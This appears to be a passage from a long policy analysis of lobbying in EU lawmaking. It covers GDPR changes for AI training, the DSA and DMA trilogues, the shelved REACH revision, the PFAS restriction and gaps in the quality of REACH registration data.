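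- Companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. A new exception would tolerate sensitive data, such as information about health, that remained in training data.
- Companies would report data breaches to regulators only if the risk was high, and within 96 hours instead of 72.
- They could refuse or charge for requests for access to data that they considered abusive.
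- Websites would have to obey a signal from the user's browser that accepted or refused tracking, though media companies would be exempt. After a refusal, a website could not ask again for six months.

Industry argues that the GDPR costs too much to follow and leaves AI developers unsure which data they may use. Meta and other companies already train models on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, so the AI clause would mainly give them legal certainty. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster who advises companies, argued that the Commission's text on AI training would create more problems than it solved (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). By July 2026, businesses were complaining that the EU was cutting rules too slowly, while digital-rights groups were complaining that it was going too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has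 pleased almost no one*).

Under the Cypriot presidency in early 2026, governments in the Council initially opposed the proposal's new definition of personal data. White reports that an earlier joint opinion against the definition from the EU's data protection authorities supported their position. It probably helped that these authorities are experts with no commercial stake in the dispute. In the debate over REACH, environmental groups had no comparable body to supply them with figures.

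In March 2026 Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries emailed a Danish official to say he had heard about the retreat and to ask for a conversation. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), an investigation by LobbyControl with Corporate Europe Observatory, treats the email as a turning point, after which the Irish presidency restored many of the Commission's ideas. The email shows that Meta was closely following closed negotiations and knew whom to ask, but not that the conversation took place or changed anything.

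*KI*, a September 2026 statement by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, made the strongest criticism of the Irish drafts. It objected that a leaked draft would normally put AI companies' interests above people's rights, without asking for consent or weighing each case. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". According to noyb, Germany wanted to go further and limit people's right to learn what data AI companies hold about them or to have errors corrected.

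The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the position would let companies use legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data, but would keep people's right to object. It left the definition of personal data formally unchanged and added rules on pseudonymous data instead. Large AI companies therefore got much of what they wanted on training, but not the narrower definition.

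Governments also rejected the browser signal, the one part of the Commission's plan that privacy groups had welcomed. They had likewise dropped the browser rule from the ePrivacy Regulation in 2018. Germany and France warned that the signal would harm the European economy. The Council chose to keep the 2002 directive and exempt more cookies from consent, including those for measuring audiences.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl reports that Germany wanted an impact assessment first and wanted websites to be free to ask for consent again after three months instead of four. Germany's vote was therefore not a defence of the GDPR.

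Parliament still has to agree its own position before trilogues can start. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which the website GDPR-OMNIBUS has scored by their effect on privacy, much as LobbyPlag did. According to its *Data Privacy Ranking*, the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left proposed more amendments that strengthen privacy than ones that weaken it.

In October Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business confederation reported that talks in Parliament had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*). Together with its Nordic counterparts, the confederation proposed seven amendments to simplify the rules further. Business now has more to lose from delay than privacy groups do, because the current GDPR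 applies until changes are agreed.

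## The Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, 2020–2022

The Commission proposed two laws on online platforms on 15 December 2020, when its ePrivacy proposal was almost four years old and the Council still had no position on it. Parliament and the Council moved much faster on the new proposals, agreeing on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in March 2022 and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in April, and formally adopting both by October. Large technology companies lobbied hard against the parts that would cost them most. They won some concessions but didn't stop either law.

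### What the laws require

The DSA deals mainly with illegal and harmful content. Under a directive from 2000, platforms were not liable for what users posted if they removed illegal material once they knew about it. The DSA keeps this exemption but requires platforms to explain why they removed a post and let the user complain. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* lists risks to elections, public health and the safety of minors among these. These large platforms choose and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year.

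The DMA deals with competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. Google may not rank its own services above those of rivals, Apple must allow other companies' app stores on iPhones, and Meta needs users' consent to combine their data from different services. The Commission can impose large fines under both laws.

### Why both passed so quickly

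Kausche and Weiss argue in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that by early 2020 nearly everyone involved wanted stricter rules. Scandals such as Cambridge Analytica had damaged the platforms' reputation, and even Mark Zuckerberg had called for governments to play a more active role. In late 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal research, testified to the parliamentary committee in charge of both laws.

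Governments also had fewer reasons to delay the DSA and DMA than the ePrivacy Regulation, because neither law threatened their access to telephone records. Most of the companies facing the heaviest duties were American. France, which strongly supported both laws, took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and had a presidential election in April. Negotiators finished the DSA the day before the election's final round.

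Platforms stood to gain from the DSA because, without it, more countries might have passed their own laws on online content. Germany and Austria had already done so, and platforms were fighting the Austrian law in court, as *Is the Digital Services Act Here to Protect Users?* describes. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) found that many companies welcomed common rules in their replies to the Commission's consultation and concentrated their lobbying on the costliest provisions, such as limits on targeted advertising and duties to connect with rival services.

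### Google's plan and the wider campaign

In October 2020 the French weekly *Le Point* published an internal Google document outlining a two-month plan to lobby against the new rules. According to The Irish Times' *Google apologises to Thierry Breton over plan to target EU commissioner*, the aims included removing "unreasonable constraints" on Google's business and increasing "pushback" against Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. Google also considered stirring up conflict between Commission departments and getting help from the US government. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, apologised to Breton and said he had neither seen nor approved the plan.

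There is little sign that the part of the plan about Breton worked. He stayed in charge and presented the proposals two months later with Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner. The leak may even have helped him, because he could then dismiss Google's objections as part of a campaign.

Google and the other companies also paid for research. A Google-funded study by the think tank ECIPE estimated that the new rules could cost the EU about €85 billion in GDP. In 2021 the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, also working for Google, estimated that restricting personalised advertising could cost €76–106 billion a year. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch campaign group SOMO, reports that a former chief competition economist at the Commission quickly challenged the ECIPE study. Oxera, a consultancy that wrote similar reports for Amazon, told SOMO that it reached its own conclusions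 and that its work was not lobbying. Industry funding does not necessarily make a study wrong, but ECIPE made its estimate before the Commission had published a draft of the rules.

Large companies sponsored several groups that spoke for small businesses. Gorwa and colleagues found that Allied for Startups, funded by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, published ten press releases on the planned rules in 2020, but had listed only one on any subject before then. The group denies that its sponsors influence its positions. Another group, the Connected Commerce Council, sent members of Parliament voting recommendations that listed small firms as signatories. When journalists contacted those firms, most did not remember signing. The council told SOMO that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website.

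The companies had easy access to the Commission. Google reported 33 meetings with it in 2020, including 19 with commissioners. Kausche and Weiss counted only meetings that clearly concerned the DSA. They found that the teams of Breton and Vestager held 13 with Google and 11 with Meta from 2020 to 2022. Meta spent about €8 million on EU lobbying in 2022 and employed the equivalent of 17 full-time lobbyists. In the first nine months of 2021, it also bought almost €7 million of newspaper advertisements in Germany, many of them about how small businesses used Facebook.

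Gorwa and colleagues found no sign that the platforms asked their users to protest, although they could have reached hundreds of millions of Europeans with a notification. YouTube had urged its video creators to oppose the Copyright Directive a few years earlier. Gorwa and colleagues suggest that companies may have doubted that Europeans would support them, or thought that consumers had little influence over the Commission.

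### How the trilogues worked

The share of EU laws adopted at first reading, nearly always after trilogues, rose from 29% in 1999–2004 to 85% in 2009–2014, according to a 2016 inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The talks on the DSA and DMA followed the usual steps:

1. **Mandates.** Each side agrees an opening position. The Council did so for both laws on 25 November 2021. Parliament followed on 15 December for the DMA and 20 January 2022 for the DSA.
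2. **The four-column document.** Officials put the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position side by side in a table. The fourth column starts out empty and fills up with compromise wording.
3. **Technical meetings.** Civil servants from the three institutions go through the table line by line and clear up what they can. The politicians must approve the results.
4. **Political meetings.** Members of Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission negotiate the points that remain. Several dozen people may attend, including staff.
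5. **The package.** Negotiators usually leave the hardest points until last and settle them together, so that each side can give way on one point in return for another.
6. **Approval.** National ambassadors and the parliamentary committee check the deal before Parliament and the Council vote on it.

Everything in the fourth column is provisional until the package is complete. A negotiator may accept the other side's wording in February and withdraw that acceptance in March if they get nothing in return. Even someone with the latest table can misjudge where the talks stand, because it doesn't show what was traded for the agreed wording.

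### Targeted advertising and messaging

Targeted advertising uses data about people's behaviour to decide which advertisements to show them. In October 2020 Parliament asked the Commission to consider phasing it out and eventually banning it. The Commission proposed only that platforms label advertisements and tell users why they were seeing them. Some members of Parliament kept pushing for a general ban but couldn't win a majority, and Parliament's position of January 2022 contained narrower limits.

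Parliament wanted the DMA to require gatekeepers to let users of rival messaging apps and social networks contact people on the gatekeepers' services. A new messaging app is of little use to someone whose contacts are all on WhatsApp, so this duty could have helped small competitors a great deal.

| | Commission, 2020 | Council, 2021 | Parliament, 2021–2022 | Final law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
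| Targeted advertising (DSA) | Labels and explanations | No ban | No targeting of minors or use of sensitive data; refusing consent as easy as giving it | No targeting of users known to be minors; no targeting by profiles based on sensitive data |
| Connecting with rivals (DMA) | No duty for messaging or social networks | No duty for messaging or social networks | Messaging and social networks | Messaging only, in stages |

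SOMO writes that policymakers dropped the general advertising ban because they feared being called enemies of small business and innovation. That fear may have played a part, since companies constantly argued that a ban would hurt both. In September 2021, for example, Meta told the Commission that a ban would harm small firms. The ban failed in Parliament before the DSA trilogues began, so their secrecy can't explain its defeat.

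In the trilogue, Parliament got the Council to accept both of its narrower bans but lost the rule on refusing consent. The ban on targeting minors applies only if a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and platforms don't have to collect extra data to find out. Kausche and Weiss think this could make the ban ineffective. However, requiring platforms to check every user's age would make them collect more data about adults as well.

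The messaging duty also survived in reduced form. If a rival asks, a gatekeeper must first open text messages and file sharing between two people to that rival, then group chats within two years of the Commission designating the service, and calls within four. Negotiators left social networks for a later review. Security experts had warned that connecting different apps could weaken encryption, and the final text requires gatekeepers to preserve the same level of security. The platforms had lobbied against such duties, and neither the Commission nor the Council had originally included this one, so Parliament got much more of what it wanted on messaging from the trilogue than the companies did.

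Companies did better on some other parts of the DMA. Apple can restrict outside app stores where this is strictly necessary to protect the device, an exception it had lobbied for. The final law still allows structural remedies against a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules, so SOMO overstates Google's success when it says the company got structural separation (breaking up a company) removed as a penalty.

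### Who saw the drafts, and when

Negotiators, their staff and national delegations see new versions of the table during the talks. Lobbyists may hear about them from any of these people, while the public mostly has to wait or rely on leaks.

On 7 February 2022, four civil society organisations asked Parliament for the latest table from the DMA negotiations. Parliament sent them a link to an old version. They recognised it as old from leaked documents and asked again on 26 February. Parliament released the table on 27 April, after the negotiators had reached their deal on 24 March. FragDenStaat's *Trilogue Documents EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses* (2023), written by one of the organisations, accuses Parliament of stalling. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament dealt with a request* (2023) found maladministration but no evidence that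 the delay was intentional. Parliament blamed an administrative error, consultations with the other institutions and a large number of similar requests, but also admitted to concerns about releasing the table during the talks.

Parliament should have known the rules, since it had lost a court case over them four years earlier. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, had asked for the tables from current negotiations. Parliament identified seven and blanked out the fourth column in two of them, according to Agence Europe's *Documents used in ongoing legislative negotiations between EU institutions*. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court held that Parliament cannot presume that the fourth column is confidential. *Transparency of Legislative Procedures and Access to Acts of Trilogues* (Martines, 2018) explains that an institution may still refuse access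 if it can point to a foreseeable harm, not just a hypothetical one. But the tables have to be requested individually, and De Capitani was still getting them that way in 2026.

The judgment went further than the Ombudsman had in 2016. She had proposed that the institutions publish dates and summary agendas around each meeting, but publish the tables only after talks had ended. She reasoned that a provisional concession might look final if published, and that negotiators might then stop making concessions. She also acknowledged a fear that more openness would drive the real bargaining into unrecorded conversations. These concerns are reasonable, but they are much weaker when well-connected lobbyists already know what is in the tables, because withholding the tables from everyone else doesn't protect negotiators from those lobbyists.

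The Commission was also slow to disclose what companies had sent it. In a December 2024 inquiry, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had withheld entire submissions on the DMA, many from large technology companies, because it said they contained commercial secrets. Some proposed amendments to the law. The Ombudsman's staff read the submissions and saw no obvious business secrets in several of them.

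### Whether trilogues favour business

The usual argument is that secrecy favours large companies because they have more contacts and staff. Parts of this argument are well documented. Gorwa and colleagues cite a 2022 meeting between Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as an example of lobbying during the trilogues. Kausche and Weiss report that Google and Meta met Irish policymakers in November 2021 on the understanding that nobody would take detailed notes. Neither account shows that the meeting it describes changed the law.

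Research on trilogues has focused more on how they work than on who wins. Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood (2015), in *The culture of trilogues*, describe them as a mixture of diplomacy and party politics. Brandsma (2019), in *Transparency of EU informal trilogues through public feedback in the European Parliament*, checked whether Parliament's negotiators reported back to their committees in public. For most trilogues they didn't, and the reports they did give were often thin. *Transparency and trilogues* finds that the institutions fall far short of the standard set in the De Capitani case, but notes that scholars disagree about the benefits of more openness.

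Dür and colleagues found that business did better when Parliament was only consulted, but they compared legal procedures, so their finding doesn't test the effect of trilogues. A better test would compare similar laws negotiated with and without trilogues, but few important laws are now passed without them. In the closed negotiations on the DSA and DMA, the provisions on advertising and messaging moved towards Parliament's position, which counts against the idea that trilogues always help business. However, the exception for app stores moved in the other direction, and a different choice of provisions would give a different result.

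### Liability and the charge of regulatory capture

Kausche and Weiss call the DSA a case of "weak regulatory capture", meaning that the law leaves the public better off than before but serves the platforms more than it should. They traced the lobbying of Google and Meta through 214 documents, including notes of meetings obtained through freedom of information requests. Both companies argued for "responsibility" instead of legal liability for users' posts, and for flexible rules that did not prescribe particular technology. Early plans for the DSA had pointed towards stricter liability, but the final law kept the platforms' liability exemption.

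The documents show that the companies asked to keep their exemption from liability and got it, but they are weaker evidence that lobbying was the reason. The Commission considered making the exemption depend on compliance with the new duties, but its impact assessment rejected this because it would burden authorities and create legal uncertainty. The Commission also rejected a duty to monitor all content, partly to protect users' freedom of expression. Digital-rights groups wanted to keep the exemption too, since a platform that is liable for every post has a strong reason to delete anything doubtful. If the companies' opponents agreed with them on this point, the companies may have got what they wanted without having much influence on the decision.

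As with REACH, how strong the DSA looks also depends on what it is compared with. Kausche and Weiss mainly compare it with the ambitions of 2019. It looks stronger when compared with the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which would have continued to apply unchanged if the DSA had failed, because large platforms now face audits, risk assessments and direct supervision by the Commission.

### A divided industry

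Many European companies wanted the DMA. In autumn 2020 Spotify introduced von der Leyen's team to the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigned mainly against Apple's control of its app store. The coalition's members included the music service Deezer, the email provider Proton, the American games company Epic and two associations of European publishers. Telecoms operators, which had long complained that American platforms faced lighter rules than they did, also supported the DMA.

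These companies weakened the platforms' case in ways that citizen groups alone could not have. The platforms argued that strict rules would hurt European innovation, but Spotify, one of Europe's best-known technology companies, was asking for them. Spotify could also supply commercial detail about how app stores treated their business customers, so the Commission didn't have to depend on Apple for that information, whereas in the REACH dispute it had depended on industry for company figures.

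The platforms probably put so much money into groups that claimed to represent small firms because they needed to show those firms' support. Kausche and Weiss cite evidence that most small and medium-sized businesses favoured stricter regulation of large platforms, though these businesses might have felt differently about rules that made it harder to reach customers.

That second concern helps explain why the division did less to restrict targeted advertising. Publishers wanted the DMA to protect them from Google and Apple, but many of them also earned money from tracking their readers, as they had pointed out in the ePrivacy dispute. Their interests were much closer to Google's on a general ban on targeted advertising.

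## The abandoned REACH revision and the PFAS restriction, 2020–2026

The large platforms failed to stop the DSA and DMA, but the chemical industry avoided a stricter REACH because the Commission never proposed the revision it had promised in 2020. Parliament and the Council therefore never voted on one. A plan to ban most uses of PFAS, a family of thousands of very persistent chemicals, has advanced slowly under the existing law, and the EU has passed a law that reduces companies' labelling duties.

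### The promise of 2020

In October 2020 the Commission published its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, part of the environmental programme of von der Leyen's first term. It promised to revise REACH so that authorities could identify harmful chemicals earlier and remove them sooner. Food Packaging Forum's *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* (2026) summarises an investigation in which Corporate Europe Observatory read the minutes of lobby meetings held in 2025. These were some of the most disputed ideas:

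- Companies would register safety data on polymers, which REACH exempts.
- A "mixture factor" would lower the exposure that counts as safe, because people come into contact with many chemicals at once. With a factor of five, for example, a safe daily dose of 10 micrograms would become 2.
- The Commission could use a fast track to remove more kinds of harmful chemicals from consumer products.
- Companies could use harmful chemicals only where the use was necessary and no acceptable alternative existed.
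- Authorities would compare the regulatory options before they acted on a substance.

Industry wanted the comparison of options, which could slow regulation, and opposed the rest. Its objection to the mixture factor has some merit, since applying one factor to every substance would also tighten limits on chemicals that add nothing to a harmful mixture. But a more precise rule would need data that doesn't exist, because nobody can test all the combinations people encounter.

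### Five years without a proposal

The Commission first planned to propose the REACH revision by the end of 2022. It then moved the date to the end of 2023, and later left the revision out of its 2024 work programme. In April 2022 it had published a restrictions roadmap listing groups of chemicals, including PFAS, that it meant to restrict under the existing law while it worked on the new one. The roadmap was not binding, so the Commission could delay these restrictions too.

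In its July 2025 action plan for the chemical industry, the Commission promised a "targeted revision" by the end of that year, according to the National Law Review. It also announced a Critical Chemicals Alliance with governments and companies to look for ways to keep important production in Europe. By then the revision's goals had shifted as the Commission's priorities moved from the environment to industrial competitiveness, according to Weizman (2026) in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*.

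The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) compared Cefic's demands with ideas the Commission had shared with national experts. EEB's *Too little, too late* argues that the Commission was echoing Cefic's key demands. The overlap shows that the two wanted similar things, but the Commission might have reached the same ideas by itself if it had decided to cut costs.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version of the impact assessment on 26 September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission could have submitted a revised version, so the rejection explains the missed 2025 deadline better than it explains the 2026 decision to set aside the full revision.

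On 27 April 2026, Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told Parliament's environment committee that the Commission had decided "to not open REACH at this point". She said companies needed certainty and predictability (Ranger 2026, *EU REACH regulation*).

When an issue leaves the agenda like this, before anyone has to vote on it, political scientists call it a non-decision. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. Parliament can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse. An industry can therefore prevent a proposal if the Commission keeps postponing it, without needing the blocking minority of governments or the majority in Parliament that it would take to defeat one. Dür and colleagues' sample does not include such cases.

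Who gained depends again on the baseline. Nobody gained or lost compared with the existing REACH, which stayed in force. Compared with the 2020 strategy, industry avoided most of what it had opposed. Environmental groups lost the reforms they wanted, but they also avoided a revision that might by then have weakened the law. The German chemical industry association, VCI, welcomed the decision and pointed out that REACH was already among the strictest chemicals laws in the world. Corporate Europe Observatory says the industry is attached to REACH because companies have spent twenty years learning to meet its requirements and exploit its weaknesses.

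### Changing the annexes instead

Roswall said that the Commission would look for "simplification and modernisation by way of comitology", a procedure in which the Commission acts with the approval of a committee of national officials. REACH's articles set out the main duties, and its annexes contain details such as the data that companies must submit and the list of restricted substances. Changing the articles takes a new law, but the Commission can change many of the annexes through comitology.

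This limits which changes are still possible. According to the National Law Review, polymer registration and changes to the authorisation procedure are ruled out, but the Commission could still ask for more data on substances that companies sell in small amounts. The fate of the mixture assessment factor is less certain, because it might fit into the annex on safety assessments. In September, Lorusso (2026) was still raising the question in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

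Under the plan, Parliament loses the right to amend the reform but keeps a veto, so Weizman's description of the plan as excluding Parliament is slightly too strong. Changes to the REACH annexes still follow an older form of comitology, which gives Parliament three months to veto a draft, though only on limited grounds and with a majority of all its members. Parliament used this power in February 2020 against a draft that would have allowed lead in recycled PVC. But it can't accept simpler paperwork on condition that companies register polymers, as it could in a trilogue.

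Dür and colleagues found that business did better when Parliament was only consulted, which suggests that industry will benefit from this route. Citizen groups can still publicise a bad draft, but they have no rapporteur to persuade and cannot offer amendments.

But the procedure doesn't always favour industry. According to the National Law Review, the Commission added new hazard classes to the EU's chemical labelling rules by changing annexes, with large effects on companies. The PFAS restriction would also become law through a change to an annex. The Commission controls the content of these changes, subject to enough governments agreeing, so the result depends heavily on what the Commission wants.

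It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted any part of the promised simplification. A spokesperson told Ranger in spring 2026 that work would continue, including on enforcement at the EU's borders.

### Why the Commission gave up

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings in 2025 between industry and the relevant members of the Commission, including von der Leyen. Industry appeared to support a more ambitious revision in only five of them. The Food Packaging Forum puts the number of meetings with non-governmental organisations at 14 in its summary and 19 in its text, so industry had roughly five to seven times as many.

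These meetings show that industry had access to the Commission, but not that it influenced the outcome. A Commission that had already made competitiveness its priority would have wanted to hear from industry anyway. The meetings also took place about three years after the first postponement, so they could have affected only the last stage.

High energy prices fit the timing better. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European chemical companies, which use gas as both fuel and raw material, had to pay several times as much for it as their American competitors. Cefic counted announced closures of more than 11 million tonnes of production capacity in 2023 and 2024. In a speech in April 2026, Roswall also stressed that chemicals, plastics and fertilisers all depend on fossil fuels, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

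Leaving REACH unrevised does not lower gas prices. Industry would answer that companies with thin margins can't absorb new testing costs on top of high energy costs, and that investors look at the total. This is a reasonable argument for delay or longer transition periods, but a weaker one for dropping polymer registration altogether, because the information would remain useful long after energy prices had fallen.

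The National Law Review names Germany, which has the EU's largest chemical industry, as a main source of the growing pressure on the Commission. In March 2026, Germany's environment ministry presented a national agenda for a competitive chemical industry. A Council of the EU paper also records that several governments had concerns about the targeted revision. They raised these while discussing a separate law on the EU's chemicals agency, so some may have worried about how the revision would fit with that law rather than about stricter rules.

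The 2024 European elections also made it riskier for the Commission to propose a stricter REACH. The European People's Party can now pass laws with the parties to its right instead of with the Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens. That majority could have weakened the proposal, and the Commission would have found it hard to control the result. The National Law Review reports that the Commission held long discussions with members of Parliament before it decided.

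The delays of 2022 and 2023 came before both the elections and the meetings of 2025, so neither can explain them. Probably the energy crisis made the Commission hesitate, and the new majority and German pressure then made it easier to abandon the revision than to continue. Industry lobbied throughout and no doubt helped turn a general concern about costs into opposition to particular reforms, but nobody has shown that the Commission would have gone ahead without that lobbying.

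### The PFAS restriction

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) contain carbon-fluorine bonds so stable that the chemicals hardly break down. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, which makes them useful in raincoats, frying pans, seals, medical devices and chip factories. Studies have linked some PFAS to cancer, reduced fertility and weaker responses to vaccines.

About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). Restricting them one at a time works badly because a restriction takes five years on average and manufacturers often switch to a similar PFAS that may be just as harmful. The auditors also found that the principle of "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because most are not registered under REACH. Huppe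 (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'*, gives the example of PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans. PTFE is a polymer, so the exemption for polymers the Commission introduced in 2003 still affects what authorities know about it.

Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway therefore proposed to restrict the whole PFAS family. They announced their intention in 2020 and submitted the proposal in 2023. It would ban the manufacture, sale and use of PFAS after an 18-month transition, with exemptions of a further five or 12 years for many uses where substitutes were not ready. It would also exempt active substances in medicines and pesticides, which other EU laws cover.

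The 2023 consultation received more than 5,000 comments, many from companies that wanted exemptions. In August 2025 the five countries published a revised proposal. They now also considered letting companies in some sectors, including electronics and transport, keep using PFAS if they controlled their emissions.

Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) have assessed the proposal. The risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. It found existing rules insufficient and wanted exempted companies to have a PFAS management plan for each site, label consumer products and report emissions, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026). The socio-economic committee, which weighs costs against benefits, supported a restriction with targeted exemptions in its draft opinion that month. It adopted its final opinion on 19 November,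 according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). The formal process had begun almost five and a half years earlier.

The Commission must now draft the restriction. The committee of national officials will vote on it, and Parliament and the Council can then veto the result. White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected year of adoption. Until then, companies can continue to sell most PFAS.

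The exemptions will decide how much the restriction achieves. The EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026) says that campaign groups want only a few, all with strict time limits. According to slides by ECHA (2026), the committees did no detailed evaluation of eight sectors that the five countries added after the 2023 consultation:

- printing
- seals
- machinery
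- other medical uses
- military uses
- explosives
- technical textiles
- broader industrial uses.

In these sectors, the Commission and governments will have less independent analysis for checking companies' claims that they have no substitute for PFAS. Companies that sell PFAS-free alternatives can supply some of the missing evidence, though they stand to gain from a strict ban.

The proposal's breadth has also had a drawback. The European Court of Auditors found that nobody had started another EU restriction on PFAS since the five countries submitted theirs, although the EU has finished some that were already under way, such as one on firefighting foams. Some governments have passed stricter national rules rather than wait. The auditors want the Commission to speed up the decision without prejudging its outcome, and to shorten the procedures for PFAS generally by 2029. They did not examine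 what a restriction would cost the economy, so their report is better evidence of how slow the procedure is than of how many exemptions the EU should grant.

### Testing the plastics sector's arguments

In January 2025 the Forever Lobbying Project, an investigation by journalists in 16 countries coordinated by *Le Monde*, published an analysis of the campaign against the restriction. Working with academics, the journalists collected 1,178 arguments from the plastics sector and checked whether the evidence supported them. They concluded that many were exaggerated, misleading or false.

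Manufacturers of fluoropolymers, the group of plastics that includes PTFE, argued that their products met the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) criteria for "polymers of low concern". The journalists asked the OECD, which answered that its members had never agreed on such criteria. The manufacturers had relied on scientific articles, some of whose authors worked for companies that make or use fluoropolymers.

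Individual checks like this one are more informative than the total. Lobbyists repeat each other, so the 1,178 arguments are not all separate claims, let alone separate errors. Corporate Europe Observatory was a partner in the project, so the project was not neutral, but this doesn't affect the OECD's answer.

The industry mainly replies that some uses have no substitute. Chipmakers need materials that withstand aggressive chemicals without contaminating the product, and some medical implants rely on fluoropolymers that the body tolerates well. Manufacturers add that finished fluoropolymers are stable and too large to enter human cells, so they should not fall under the same ban as smaller PFAS that accumulate in blood. Critics answer that factories release smaller PFAS when they make fluoropolymers, and that the plastics must still be disposed of as waste.

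The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Chip factories may still need fluoropolymers even if the claim that they are safe is weak, but a lack of substitutes there doesn't justify using PFAS in raincoats. The socio-economic committee's support for targeted exemptions partly bears out the industry's point about substitutes, but the committee also supports restricting the whole PFAS family, including the fluoropolymers that the industry wants left out.

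### The chemicals omnibus

The Commission proposed reducing companies' duties more readily. In July 2025, alongside its action plan, it presented Omnibus VI, which amends the EU's rules on chemical labels, cosmetics and fertilisers. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU reaches deal to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026) reports, and the Council gave its final approval in November. The process took about 16 months. By the end of 2023, the Commission had already spent longer than that postponing the REACH revision, counting from the strategy.

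Companies will have 15 months instead of six to produce new labels, and should save at least €363 million, according to Dobler's *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (2026). They can also give more product information digitally. Revised labelling rules will apply from January 2030 instead of January 2028 (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). The Council says the law maintains health and environmental protections. That is plausible where the law cuts duplicate paperwork, but the longer deadline for labels also means that some customers will wait longer to learn about a newly recognised hazard.

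The two members who led Parliament's work came from the European People's Party and the European Conservatives and Reformists, a group further to the right, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)* (2026). Landbell Group's *What's happening?* (2026) reports that Parliament nonetheless opposed a provision that would have allowed cosmetics to contain some substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction if the known danger came from swallowing or inhaling them. The final law instead gradually phases out certain substances of this kind.

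The case fits Dür and colleagues' argument, since business gained once the Commission itself proposed cutting rules. It also shows that a public procedure in Parliament can remove an unpopular change even when the majority favours deregulation. Carcinogens in cosmetics are easy for voters to understand, and members could remove that provision while passing the rest. If the Commission includes an equally unpopular change in its simplification of the REACH annexes, members will only be able to veto the whole draft or let it pass.

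## Enforcement of REACH, the GDPR and the platform laws

Companies that failed to get the EU law they wanted have often partly avoided its effects afterwards, mainly through delays in enforcement. A chemical producer can keep selling a substance while the authorities wait for missing safety data, and a technology company can keep earning income from a disputed practice during years of investigation and appeal.

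Enforcement may be delayed because regulators have too few staff, because they depend on information from the companies they regulate, because companies fight decisions in court, or because politicians intervene. Of these four causes, only political intervention is likely to involve lobbying in the usual sense.

### Gaps in REACH registrations

Before a company can sell a substance under REACH, ECHA checks that the registration dossier is complete. It examines the quality of the data later, and only for some dossiers.

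Germany's environment agency and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) independently checked more than 3,800 REACH dossiers on substances sold in amounts of at least 100 tonnes a year, according to BfR. The first phase covered 1,814 dossiers on substances above 1,000 tonnes, as they stood in March 2014. Only one dossier met the requirements on every endpoint the agencies checked, according to the project's first report, *REACH Compliance*. Endpoints are properties a company must report, such as whether a substance damages genes. The agencies could not reach a conclusion on 42% of the dossiers, and the rest failed on at least one endpoint.

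One failure was enough to fail a whole dossier, so the results look better when entries are counted individually. For substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, *REACH Compliance* (2020) found that on average 45% of the entries for an endpoint were compliant, 24% were not and 31% remained undecided. Results were worse for substances above 1,000 tonnes, for which REACH requires the most data. According to the Food Packaging Forum, the figures the agencies presented for these in 2018 were 31% compliant and 32% non-compliant.

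ECHA's own checks produced higher failure rates. By the end of 2013 it had found 69% of more than 1,000 dossiers non-compliant, as one of its directors reported in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2016, 183 checks led to 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2025, 214 checks led to 208 requests, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). ECHA mostly picks dossiers in which it expects to find gaps, so these figures don't show that dossiers got worse. According to a summary of ECHA's latest five-year report on the EU's Transition Pathways website, their quality has improved.

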